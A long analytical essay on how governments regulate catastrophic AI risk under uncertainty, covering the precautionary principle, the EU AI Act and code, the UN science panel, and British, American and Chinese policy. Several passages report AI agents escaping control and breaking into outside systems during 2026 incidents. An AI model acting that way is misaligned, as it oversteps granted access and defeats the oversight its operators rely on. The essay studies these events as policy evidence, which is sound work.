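The usual objection to early regulation is that it costs too much and is hard to undo. Casper and colleagues think process rules largely avoid the first problem. A registration rule that covers too many companies makes some of them do unnecessary paperwork, and the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the 15 goals would require.

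Reporting systems can still be expensive for governments. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. A reporting system for AI would probably cost much less, since only a few companies build the most capable models.

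A bigger problem is that a process rule may fail to produce good evidence. The California report describes low compliance even with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to medicines and vaccines, and warns that requiring too much reporting can bury the important reports. It also cites a New York AI policy that may have had little effect because companies could decide whether it applied to them. If companies do not report incidents, a minister may take a nearly empty incident register as a sign of safety. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security therefore also applies to process rules.

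Companies may also comply without being candid. Lawyers already advise engineers not to write down dangers, because opponents can use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues think mandatory documents and outside scrutiny would overcome this reluctance. Those measures might, but a company that knows courts will compare its mandatory risk report with its competitors' reports has an incentive to word it very carefully.

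How hard a rule is to undo depends more on its legal form than on whether it is a process rule. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares an American executive order with the European Union's AI Act. President Biden's order of October 2023 included binding reporting requirements, and President Trump revoked it 15 months later. The AI Act will be difficult to amend, though officials can change some parts more easily. The American reporting requirements were so easy to undo that they ended before they built up much of a record. A law that expires after a few years unless legislators renew it could avoid both problems.

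Process rules can also go out of date, especially if they cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Casper and colleagues still defend such thresholds for process rules, because governments may have no better measure until they can test models well themselves. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues would use them, if at all, mainly as a first filter that is easy to apply. An outdated threshold does less damage in a registration requirement than in a ban, which might block a harmless product.

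Process rules are a fairly good answer to the objection about cost, but they protect people only once someone acts on what they reveal. A government could meet all 15 goals and still not know what to do when a developer reports that its agents have escaped.

### California's report after the veto

In September 2024, Newsom asked three academics to lead a report on how California should govern advanced AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-written the argument for a high evidentiary standard. Four of her co-authors also worked on the report, including Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers. The final version came out in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

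The California Report on Frontier AI Policy interpreted "evidence" broadly, to include computer models, simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which people try to make an AI system misbehave, as well as harms that have already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This is a good reply to people who call every future harm "theoretical", but the comparison is limited. Physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, and there is no comparable theory for predicting when an AI system will escape human control.

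The authors also wrote that evidence of weapons risk and loss of control had grown since the veto, and even since their draft in March 2025. Much of it came from developers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Neither this evidence nor that summer's biology trial settled the question.

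The report warns that the chance to act may not last, using the early internet as its example. Engineers designed the network for a small, trusted community, and researchers pointed out security weaknesses for years. In 1988, a graduate student's self-copying program got out of his control and compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, and by then its basic design was hard to change. A security law in the 1970s might not have worked, but waiting clearly made some later choices harder.

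Kolt and colleagues explain why waiting for better evidence can make a measure less effective. Closing a border does most to stop a disease before it has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they have good evidence, closing the border may achieve little. For risks like this, the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. This does not apply to every AI risk, since officials can improve some defences, such as network security, at almost any time.

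The report recommended more transparency, independent testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, the kinds of rules that both sides had supported. It did little to resolve the harder disagreement over when a government should restrict a model while the evidence is still incomplete.

### What tobacco, oil and BSE can teach

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and the California report examines the same two industries. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

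Tobacco and oil companies had good evidence and kept it from the public. AI companies may also be hiding evidence, but on some questions, such as how the models of 2029 will behave, nobody knows the answer yet. The comparison is therefore a strong argument for disclosure and a weaker one for limits on what developers may build. Some people who commented on the draft of the California report objected that AI companies publish more about their risks than tobacco or oil companies did. The report says the comparison was not meant to suggest that AI companies had the same motives.

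The British government's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a closer match for official risk assessment. In February 1989, a committee of scientists advised that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. In March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in humans, which has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

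A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because officials honestly believed the risk was remote. But it concluded that their campaign of reassurance, meant to prevent an alarmist overreaction, had been a mistake. People had cited the committee's provisional opinion as if it were established science and had overlooked the committee's warning.

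Officials acted before they had proof. In 1988 they banned the cattle feed that spread the disease, and in 1989 they began to keep the riskiest offal out of human food. The inquiry considered these measures sensible but sometimes late and badly enforced. It also found that officials had not told the people enforcing them that the disease might endanger humans. A slaughterhouse inspector who had heard only that beef was safe had little reason to be strict. The reassurance thus weakened the protections already in place. An AI assessment that calls a risk remote without its caveats could similarly make the people who run safety checks less strict.

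### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected cases like this in two volumes, the first of which came out in 2001 and covered 14 hazards. Its *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first warnings about radiation to 1896 and about asbestos to 1898. Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* also lists mad cow disease. The agency noted that prevention has immediate costs for identifiable people, whereas the costs of inaction are spread more widely and usually come later. It also thought that a lack of political will had mattered more in these cases than a lack of trusted information, according to its *Science for precautionary decision-making*. If so, more research alone would often not have made governments act.

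The agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so the volume cannot show how often early warnings are right. Suppose scientists gave 1,000 warnings and 100 were correct. A historian who picked 14 cases from those 100 would find that governments had ignored a sound warning every time. The historian could have picked the same 14 cases if 900 warnings had been correct. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found no case strong enough to include.

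The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* acknowledges this gap, which the second volume, in 2013, tried to fill. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined the claim that precaution leads governments to regulate minor or non-existent risks. According to PreventionWeb, the volume's analysis of 88 supposed false alarms found only four clear ones. The Nature Institute quotes its conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

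That conclusion depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. A critical article from Cambridge Network explains that a case counted only if a government had taken preventive action and the authors had high confidence that the risk was low. An alarm that frightened the public but led to no regulation did not count, and neither did a ban on something probably harmless if the authors lacked that confidence.

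The 88 cases were all alleged false alarms, so four out of 88 also doesn't measure how often precautionary measures are unnecessary. Four unnecessary measures would be an error rate of 4% if governments had taken 100 measures in total, and 40% if they had taken ten.

False alarms are also harder to discover than missed dangers. When officials fail to act on a real hazard, patients eventually turn up in hospital. But if they ban something harmless, companies stop selling it, and scientists have less reason to study it and learn that the ban was a mistake.

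Both sides of the AI dispute cite historical examples with the same weakness. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, all of which proved to be real problems. The California report adds successes such as seat belts and building codes, but none of its main cases is a warning that proved false. A better test would start with every warning scientists gave about new technologies in a given decade, including the forgotten ones, and check whether each danger was real and what the government's response cost.

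## From admitting uncertainty to recommending precaution

Even with a complete record of past warnings, officials deciding how cautious to be about a new danger would have to judge how much harm is tolerable, who bears the burden of proof, and whether a given measure is worth its cost. Governments have written several rules for making such decisions while the science is incomplete, all called the precautionary principle. These rules differ so much that one would allow the release of almost any AI model and another almost none.

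### The missing premises

Many official statements about AI claim that the harm could be severe and that nobody knows how likely it is. No action follows from these claims alone. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) recalls that some scientists once saw a tiny chance that a particle accelerator would create a "strangelet", a structure of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a hyperdense sphere. Physicists built accelerators anyway, and few people think they were wrong to do so.

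A complete argument for precaution needs more premises. For an AI model that might help someone make a weapon, it could run like this:

1. The model could help someone kill a very large number of people.
2. Nobody can say with confidence how likely this is.
3. A chance above one in 1,000 a year is too high.
4. Until the developer shows that the chance is lower, officials will treat it as too high.
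5. Filters on the model would reduce the chance by enough to be worth their cost.

The developer should therefore install the filters. This conclusion depends on a limit on tolerable harm, because otherwise officials have nothing to compare the developer's evidence with. It also needs a rule on the burden of proof, since officials could otherwise treat an unknown chance of harm as acceptable or unacceptable. Finally, someone must have weighed the measure, or the argument supports a ban just as well as it supports filters.

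Regulators in other fields publish risk limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above one in 5,000 a year. None of the main AI assessments sets an equivalent limit.

| Assessment | How much harm is tolerable | Who must prove what | Whether a measure is worth its cost |
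|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; officials plan for the emergency |
| RAND's catastrophic risk assessment | Not stated | Not stated | Lists options for AI without choosing between them |
| Bengio and colleagues | Not stated; the missing threshold is an evidence gap | Not stated | Describes safeguards but recommends none |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Not stated | Not stated | Finds little evidence on whether governance measures work |
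| AI companies' safety frameworks | Each company sets its own limit | Partly the company | Each company chooses its safeguards |

The companies come closest to a complete argument, but they also profit from releasing the models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, which undergo rigorous independent testing, and concludes that assurance about AI largely depends on developers' goodwill.

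### Three versions of the principle

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This does little more than remove one excuse for delay, since a government still complies if it rejects a measure as too expensive or doubts that the threat is serious. Someone must also choose a target before judging which measures are "cost-effective", because the term usually means, as Phillips-Robins explains, the cheapest way to reach a target.

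The European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000) is more demanding. Officials may use the principle once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure must be proportional to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review the measure as new data arrive. They should also be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence, which most AI assessments do not do when they call for research. The Commission left elected leaders to decide how much harm is tolerable, calling this "an eminently political responsibility".

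The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains a strong version of precaution. Proponents of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If they do not fully understand the potential harm, "the activities should not proceed".

The three rules were written for other subjects. If governments extended them to AI, they would lead to different decisions about a new model whose developer cannot rule out that it would help a novice make a pathogen. The Rio wording would bar officials from refusing to require filters merely because the studies were unfinished, but they could refuse for other reasons. The Commission's tests would let officials require filters, review them at a set date and make the developer pay for a study. The Charter's wording would keep the model unreleased, perhaps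 permanently, because nobody fully understands what a large AI model can do. The companies that added filters in 2025 acted much as the Commission's tests would suggest, except that they set the level of protection themselves.

### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Phillips-Robins applies this objection to AI, which might design cures for humanity's worst diseases or might destroy humanity. A rule against any action that might lead to catastrophe would forbid both building AI and banning it, because a ban could prevent those cures.

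His other example is a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem, in which case millions of patients would suffer. If five million would suffer, the expected number harmed would be 50, far fewer than the number of lives saved. An official who looked only at the worst case would still reject the drug.

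One reply from defenders of the principle is to use it only under deep uncertainty, so that a known chance of 0.001% could never decide the matter. Phillips-Robins answers that deep uncertainty is "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking", because every decision implies a probability, a point other defenders of probabilities also make. But an implied probability can still be worthless. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who remarked that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would think of acting on it.

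Others would apply the principle only to dangers above some level of plausibility. Phillips-Robins thinks this requires the probabilities that the principle was supposed to replace, and that officials might as well use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But, as with the £100 million safeguard, experts who cannot agree on a danger's probability may still agree that it is above a low threshold.

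Philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) reserves worst-case reasoning for choices that meet three conditions: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. The heart drug fails the last condition, since the gains are thousands of lives. Filters on questions about pathogens arguably meet all three. A halt to all AI development might not, because it could delay important medicines. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle against catastrophe that considers the costs and dangers of the precaution. His objection therefore mainly weakens the case for bans and barely affects the case for inexpensive safeguards.

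A more practical difficulty is that officials can't tell from the principle which precaution to take. Phillips-Robins points out that no policy eliminates the possibility of a terrible pandemic, so officials can't use a rule of avoiding the worst case to choose between vaccines, laboratory inspections and better ventilation. He prefers cost-benefit analysis, even for risks that could kill tens of millions of people.

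Phillips-Robins acknowledges that cost-benefit analysis has its own trouble with catastrophes. The American judge Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that figure, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify spending $600 million, so anyone who could describe a disaster that officials were unable to dismiss could claim a large budget. The result also depends on how common extreme events are. Between 1871 and 2021, the main American share index fell 26.4% in its worst month. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the worst fall would have been about 15%. Analysts had 150 years of prices to show them that a bell curve was wrong, but they have no such record for AI. Phillips-Robins would therefore have officials do the calculation first, then justify the policy again in words that don't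 depend on it.

### A precaution without established harm

The clearest British example of precaution under uncertainty concerns mobile phones. In 1999 the government asked a group of experts under Sir William Stewart, a biologist and former chief scientific adviser, to examine whether phones and their masts endangered health. The group published *Mobile Phones and Health* in May 2000, five months before the Phillips inquiry reported on BSE.

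Stewart's group found that the balance of evidence did not suggest that radio waves below the existing British guidelines harmed the general population. Some experiments suggested biological effects below those levels, though such effects do not necessarily cause illness. The group concluded that it could not call such exposure "totally without potential adverse health effects", and that the gaps in knowledge justified "a precautionary approach".

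That is a "cannot rule out" finding, much like the British government's 2023 statement on AI, but Stewart's group went on to recommend precautions. It recommended adopting the international exposure limits for the public, which were about a fifth of the British ones. It wanted buyers to be able to compare the radiation from different phones, and it advised discouraging children from making non-essential calls, because their nervous systems were still developing and they faced a longer lifetime of exposure. It also asked for a research programme funded jointly by industry and government, and for another review within three years.

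The government adopted the international limits and issued leaflets with the advice on children. The group also wanted every new mast to need full planning permission, but in England ministers kept a lighter procedure for smaller masts and strengthened public consultation instead. The joint research programme began in 2001, and its final report in 2014 found no evidence that phones or masts harmed health in the ways it had studied.

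The alarm thus looks largely false in hindsight, although the programme provided little evidence about very long-term use. The precautions were still reasonable, because they cost little and nobody had to stop using a phone. The group's critics did notice one drawback. In experiments that Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz published in 2005, people who read about precautionary measures against radio waves became more worried. BSE had shown the danger of reassuring people too much, and alarming them was the opposite but milder danger.

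The example does not fully apply to AI. Phones emit a physical quantity that engineers can measure and limit, and a phone sold in 2000 did not become several times more powerful between reviews. An AI assessor could still use the same format, with a plain statement of what the evidence shows, a few cheap measures, a funded study and a date for the next review.

### The European code for AI

Signatories to the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) recognise that the precautionary principle is important where scientific data are too scarce or too poor to assess a risk completely. They do so in the introductory clauses of the safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, which companies can sign to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act.

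There, the code concludes only that companies identifying risks should extrapolate from how fast people are adopting AI models and how fast developers are improving them. A company could not, for example, ignore the risk of a model helping with weapons just because this year's model is slightly too weak to do so.

The operative commitments go further, though the code does not present them as applications of the principle. Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define in advance how much risk they would accept, and add a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

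This supplies most of the missing argument. The company has to justify going ahead, and the safety margin makes uncertainty count against release. But the company still proposes how much harm is tolerable. Two signatories could accept different chances of the same catastrophe, and the public would bear the extra risk. How far officials can challenge a company's choice depends on how the AI Act is enforced.

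Kolt and colleagues criticise the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, because failures in closely connected systems can be hard to foresee. The code's instruction to extrapolate helps a little, but extrapolation works for steady improvement and would miss an ability that appeared suddenly.

### When delay costs more than action

Kolt and colleagues draw another argument for acting early from complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts affect one another. When harm spreads from part to part, they argue, the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of acting early often only add up. Cost-benefit analysis can then support precaution, although critics usually treat the two as rivals.

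To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fault in a widely used AI agent does £1 million of damage in its first week, and the weekly damage doubles as the fault spreads to other systems. Restricting the agent from the start would prevent all the damage but cost £20 million a week in lost business.

| Weeks without a restriction | Total damage if the fault is real | Average damage if there is a 10% chance that it is real | Cost of restricting the agent for as long |
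|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £15 million | £1.5 million | £80 million |
| 8 | £255 million | £26 million | £160 million |
| 12 | £4.1 billion | £410 million | £240 million |
| 16 | £66 billion | £6.6 billion | £320 million |

If the fault is certainly real, waiting becomes the worse choice in week 8. If the chance that it is real is only 10%, this happens in week 12, and at 1% it happens in week 15. Experts whose probability estimates differ by a factor of 100 would therefore differ by only seven weeks on when to stop waiting. When harm keeps doubling, how fast it spreads can matter more than its probability, which assessors find hard to estimate.

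The argument depends on the doubling. If the fault could never do more than £100 million of damage, the restriction would not pay for itself at any point in the example. In real outbreaks, the doubling stops as victims run out and engineers make repairs. The argument also doesn't apply to every severe harm, since an explosion can kill thousands of people without spreading. Kolt and colleagues make the degree of connection central for this reason, and think AI systems in closed or weakly connected settings probably pose less severe risks.

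The downsides of acting early might multiply too. If AI speeds up medical research, a year's delay could prevent some discoveries and hold back later ones that would build on them. Kolt and colleagues claim only that the downsides of early action are "often" additive, and their example is a demand for additional guardrails after worrying interim test results. Their claim is much easier to defend for a measure like that than for a long ban.

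They also question whether governments should specify in advance what evidence would make them act. Detailed rules can't anticipate every way a complex system can fail, so they see advantages in open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion. This is a fair concern about triggers like those in the National Academies' if-then strategy, but discretion also lets a reluctant official delay indefinitely. A government could require officials to act when a trigger is met and leave them free to act sooner.

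### Assessors who may not recommend

The UN panel, like Bengio and colleagues, is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so neither group could recommend precaution even if its members agreed on every premise of the argument for it.

The *Preliminary Report* is the first output of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The central warning on its web page is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In the report, the panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel observes that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards "could mitigate risks", but does not say what developers should have to prove before they release a highly autonomous system.

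The panel is less reserved on other subjects. It writes that "proactive investment is needed" to include more of the world's languages and cultures in AI. In its chapter on human rights and democracy, it calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required". So the mandate has not kept all advice out of the report. The panel seems more willing to give advice about investment and broad direction than about limits on what companies may build.

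There is a good case for this restraint. The panel's members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, who serve in a personal capacity. It was probably easier for them to agree that a safeguard fails than to agree on a law to fix it. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel required broad scientific consensus for each finding it included. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described the result as a common baseline that any government could use.

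Governments also want different things. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Scientists who recommended a policy would have had to take a side, giving the losing side a reason to distrust the science as well.

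The panel's restraint did not stop the United States from objecting to it. The consensus rule may also work badly for catastrophic risks, because experts disagree about them more than about most subjects. The findings could omit a danger that a quarter of the members took very seriously. But the panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreements, so it could report the concern as a minority view.

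The larger problem is that nobody has to take the next step. UN News reports that at the launch, Guterres said of the science, "What we do with it is now up to all of us." That sets no deadline and makes no particular body responsible. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, says the Global Dialogue is the means of turning the panel's evidence into direction for policymakers. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, and co-led the Dialogue's session on safety. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Her model of success is aviation, where governments set up an agency in 1944 that adopts common safety standards, and AI has no such agency.

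The timing was also tight, because the panel published its report on 1 July, five days before delegates met. The next annual report is due to inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. In November 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) still proposed that the Dialogue's new co-chairs use the panel's work to guide its consultations and structure.

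Climate scientists have produced useful findings under a similar mandate. In 2015, governments agreed in Paris to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C and invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to report on that goal. The panel found in 2018 that meeting it with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. The scientists worked out what the governments' chosen limit would require, without recommending that governments make the cut.

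Governments could ask the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI a similar question. They would state the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept, and the panel would report what developers would have to demonstrate to stay below it. The panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". It has no equivalent of a climate model, so it might have to answer that no developer can yet show that the most capable systems meet the limit. Governments would then have to decide whether a company may release a model without that proof.

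## What governments decided on the same evidence

Governments have had to decide how to handle catastrophic AI risks without an agreed limit on how much risk is acceptable. By late 2026, they all had access to the same scientific assessments. The European Union had placed legal duties on developers, the US federal government had asked companies to regulate themselves, and Britain had no law on frontier AI.

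Governments had slightly different evidence. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, though American officials can still read the report.

| Government | Main measure | Stated reason | How it treats uncertainty |
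|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Legal duties for developers of the largest models, which the Commission has enforced since August 2026 | Such models could cause harm across the EU market | Presumes that a model above a computing threshold is risky unless its developer shows otherwise |
| United Kingdom | Testing, cyber defence and emergency response, with no frontier AI bill | Britain should benefit from AI, and good security would have prevented recent incidents | Monitors the risks and promises to do more "where required" |
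| United States (federal) | Voluntary accord with six companies | American leadership in AI | Relies on companies' own controls and on auditors |
| US states | Disclosure rules in California and New York, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | In California, a need for more openness about advanced models | Makes developers produce evidence, with few limits on what they build |
| China | Non-binding national guidance and company pledges | A common approach to classifying and countering risks | Suggests countermeasures for each type of risk |

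### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for advanced models depend on how much computing power a developer used in training. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread widely through the EU. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

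A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the threshold. The same model trained on half the text would fall below it. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, so the duties can apply before anyone has tested what the model can do.

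The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may argue that a particular model is harmless. The Commission can reject the argument and can also apply the duties to a smaller model that seems comparably capable. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

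The EU has been slower with other parts of the Act. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The rules for hiring will therefore take effect later than those for AI catastrophes, although researchers have much better evidence of discrimination in hiring.

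### Britain's ministers and Parliament

British ministers gave much the same answer on regulation from January to July 2026. When an MP asked in January for the timetable of an AI bill, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that the government does not speculate on future legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. In a February answer, also on Parallel Parliament, he wrote that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". Under this approach, a health regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

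After the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September how the government was responding. He cited tests by the AI Security Institute and warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it. He announced no frontier AI bill and said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

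That is a good argument for better security, but it fits poorly with the measures Narayan listed. He wrote that every incident began in a testing or development environment, and that the organisations affected had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. The main failure was therefore by the people running the agents. Yet much of the money was for potential victims, including £210 million for public services and £90 million for the wider economy. Another £115 million was for AI biosecurity and a government team to respond to incidents involving agents. None of this spending obliges a developer to follow the practices he said would have worked. Regulation at the point of use would not help either, because these agents escaped before they were in ordinary use.

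Narayan also promised to "step up our efforts where required" but did not say what would require more effort. MPs can't tell from this promise whether another breach like July's would lead to a law or another statement.

The next day, the government declined to support a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the bill, also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. A week after Narayan's statement, the committee reached a very different conclusion from the government's.

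The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, Sobel said that AI's impact was hard to predict, but that protection could not wait until the feared risks became real. Ministers had responded to the same uncertainty by promising to monitor the risks.

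The committee relied on more than uncertainty. Most of its argument is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. A government could accept that argument without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* also lists the development of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, among the things the committee would prohibit. Evidence about prisoner profiling does little to support that recommendation, which depends much more on harms that nobody has yet seen.

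The government was due to reply by 14 November. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, still described the reply as expected on 17 November.

Narayan went a little further in an October speech. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the government had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the government's possible rule on reporting incidents might apply only to operators of essential services. In that case, a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the company that lost control of the agent might not.

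In November a second committee, this one from the House of Commons alone, asked for legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the first being that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are undefined. The committee thinks ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would have the power to pause dangerous training or block a release.

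This is close to the 1983 American division between assessing a risk and managing it. It would also make someone responsible for setting the limit that the main AI assessments leave out. The committee does not set that limit itself, so ministers could accept its whole plan and still disagree about how dangerous a model should be allowed to be.

### The US federal government and the states

American federal policy moved towards government testing in June 2026 and then towards self-regulation in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. The law firm thought he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. On 29 September, he and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he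 described as corporate "self-policing".

The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and the board oversees all three. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

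Only one of the four layers is outside the company. An auditor could find a weakness that employees missed or were reluctant to raise, but a voluntary accord gives the auditor no legal power to stop a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The arrangement may not be final. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

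Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The administration therefore chose its approach before asking for the assessment, though the report could still lead it to change that approach.

Some states have passed their own laws. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to publish safety information and report incidents when it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require audits from 2028. These laws mostly respond to uncertainty by making companies disclose more. That will help officials who need evidence, but a developer can comply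 with a disclosure rule and still release a model that others consider too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the new rules, including California's, would reduce harm.

### China and India

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, sorts risks into categories and suggests countermeasures for each stage of AI development and use. Bengio and colleagues class it as voluntary guidance, like the pledges 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024. China does have binding rules on some uses of AI.

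India's clearest official statement about the evidence is Ashwini Vaishnaw's foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues. He called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature" and noted the lack of quantitative benchmarks. He also praised tests for dangerous capabilities and if-then commitments, in which a company decides in advance how it will respond. For India and other developing countries, he wrote, safety is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Two ministers could accept every finding on weapons and still disagree about how much access to give up for protection.

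### Thresholds as a middle course

A threshold lets a government apply light rules to most models and strict rules to those that might be dangerous, instead of restricting all models or none. To work, a threshold needs something to measure, someone to measure it, a consequence for models that cross it, and someone to check the result.

| Threshold | What is measured | Who measures it | What follows | Who checks |
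|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training, above 10<sup>25</sup> | The developer | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | The European Commission |
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | Operations used in training, above 10<sup>26</sup> | The developer | A report on safety tests | The federal government |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Mainly dangerous capabilities | The developer | Extra safeguards, a delay or a halt, depending on the company | Outsiders to a limited extent, with no standard audit |

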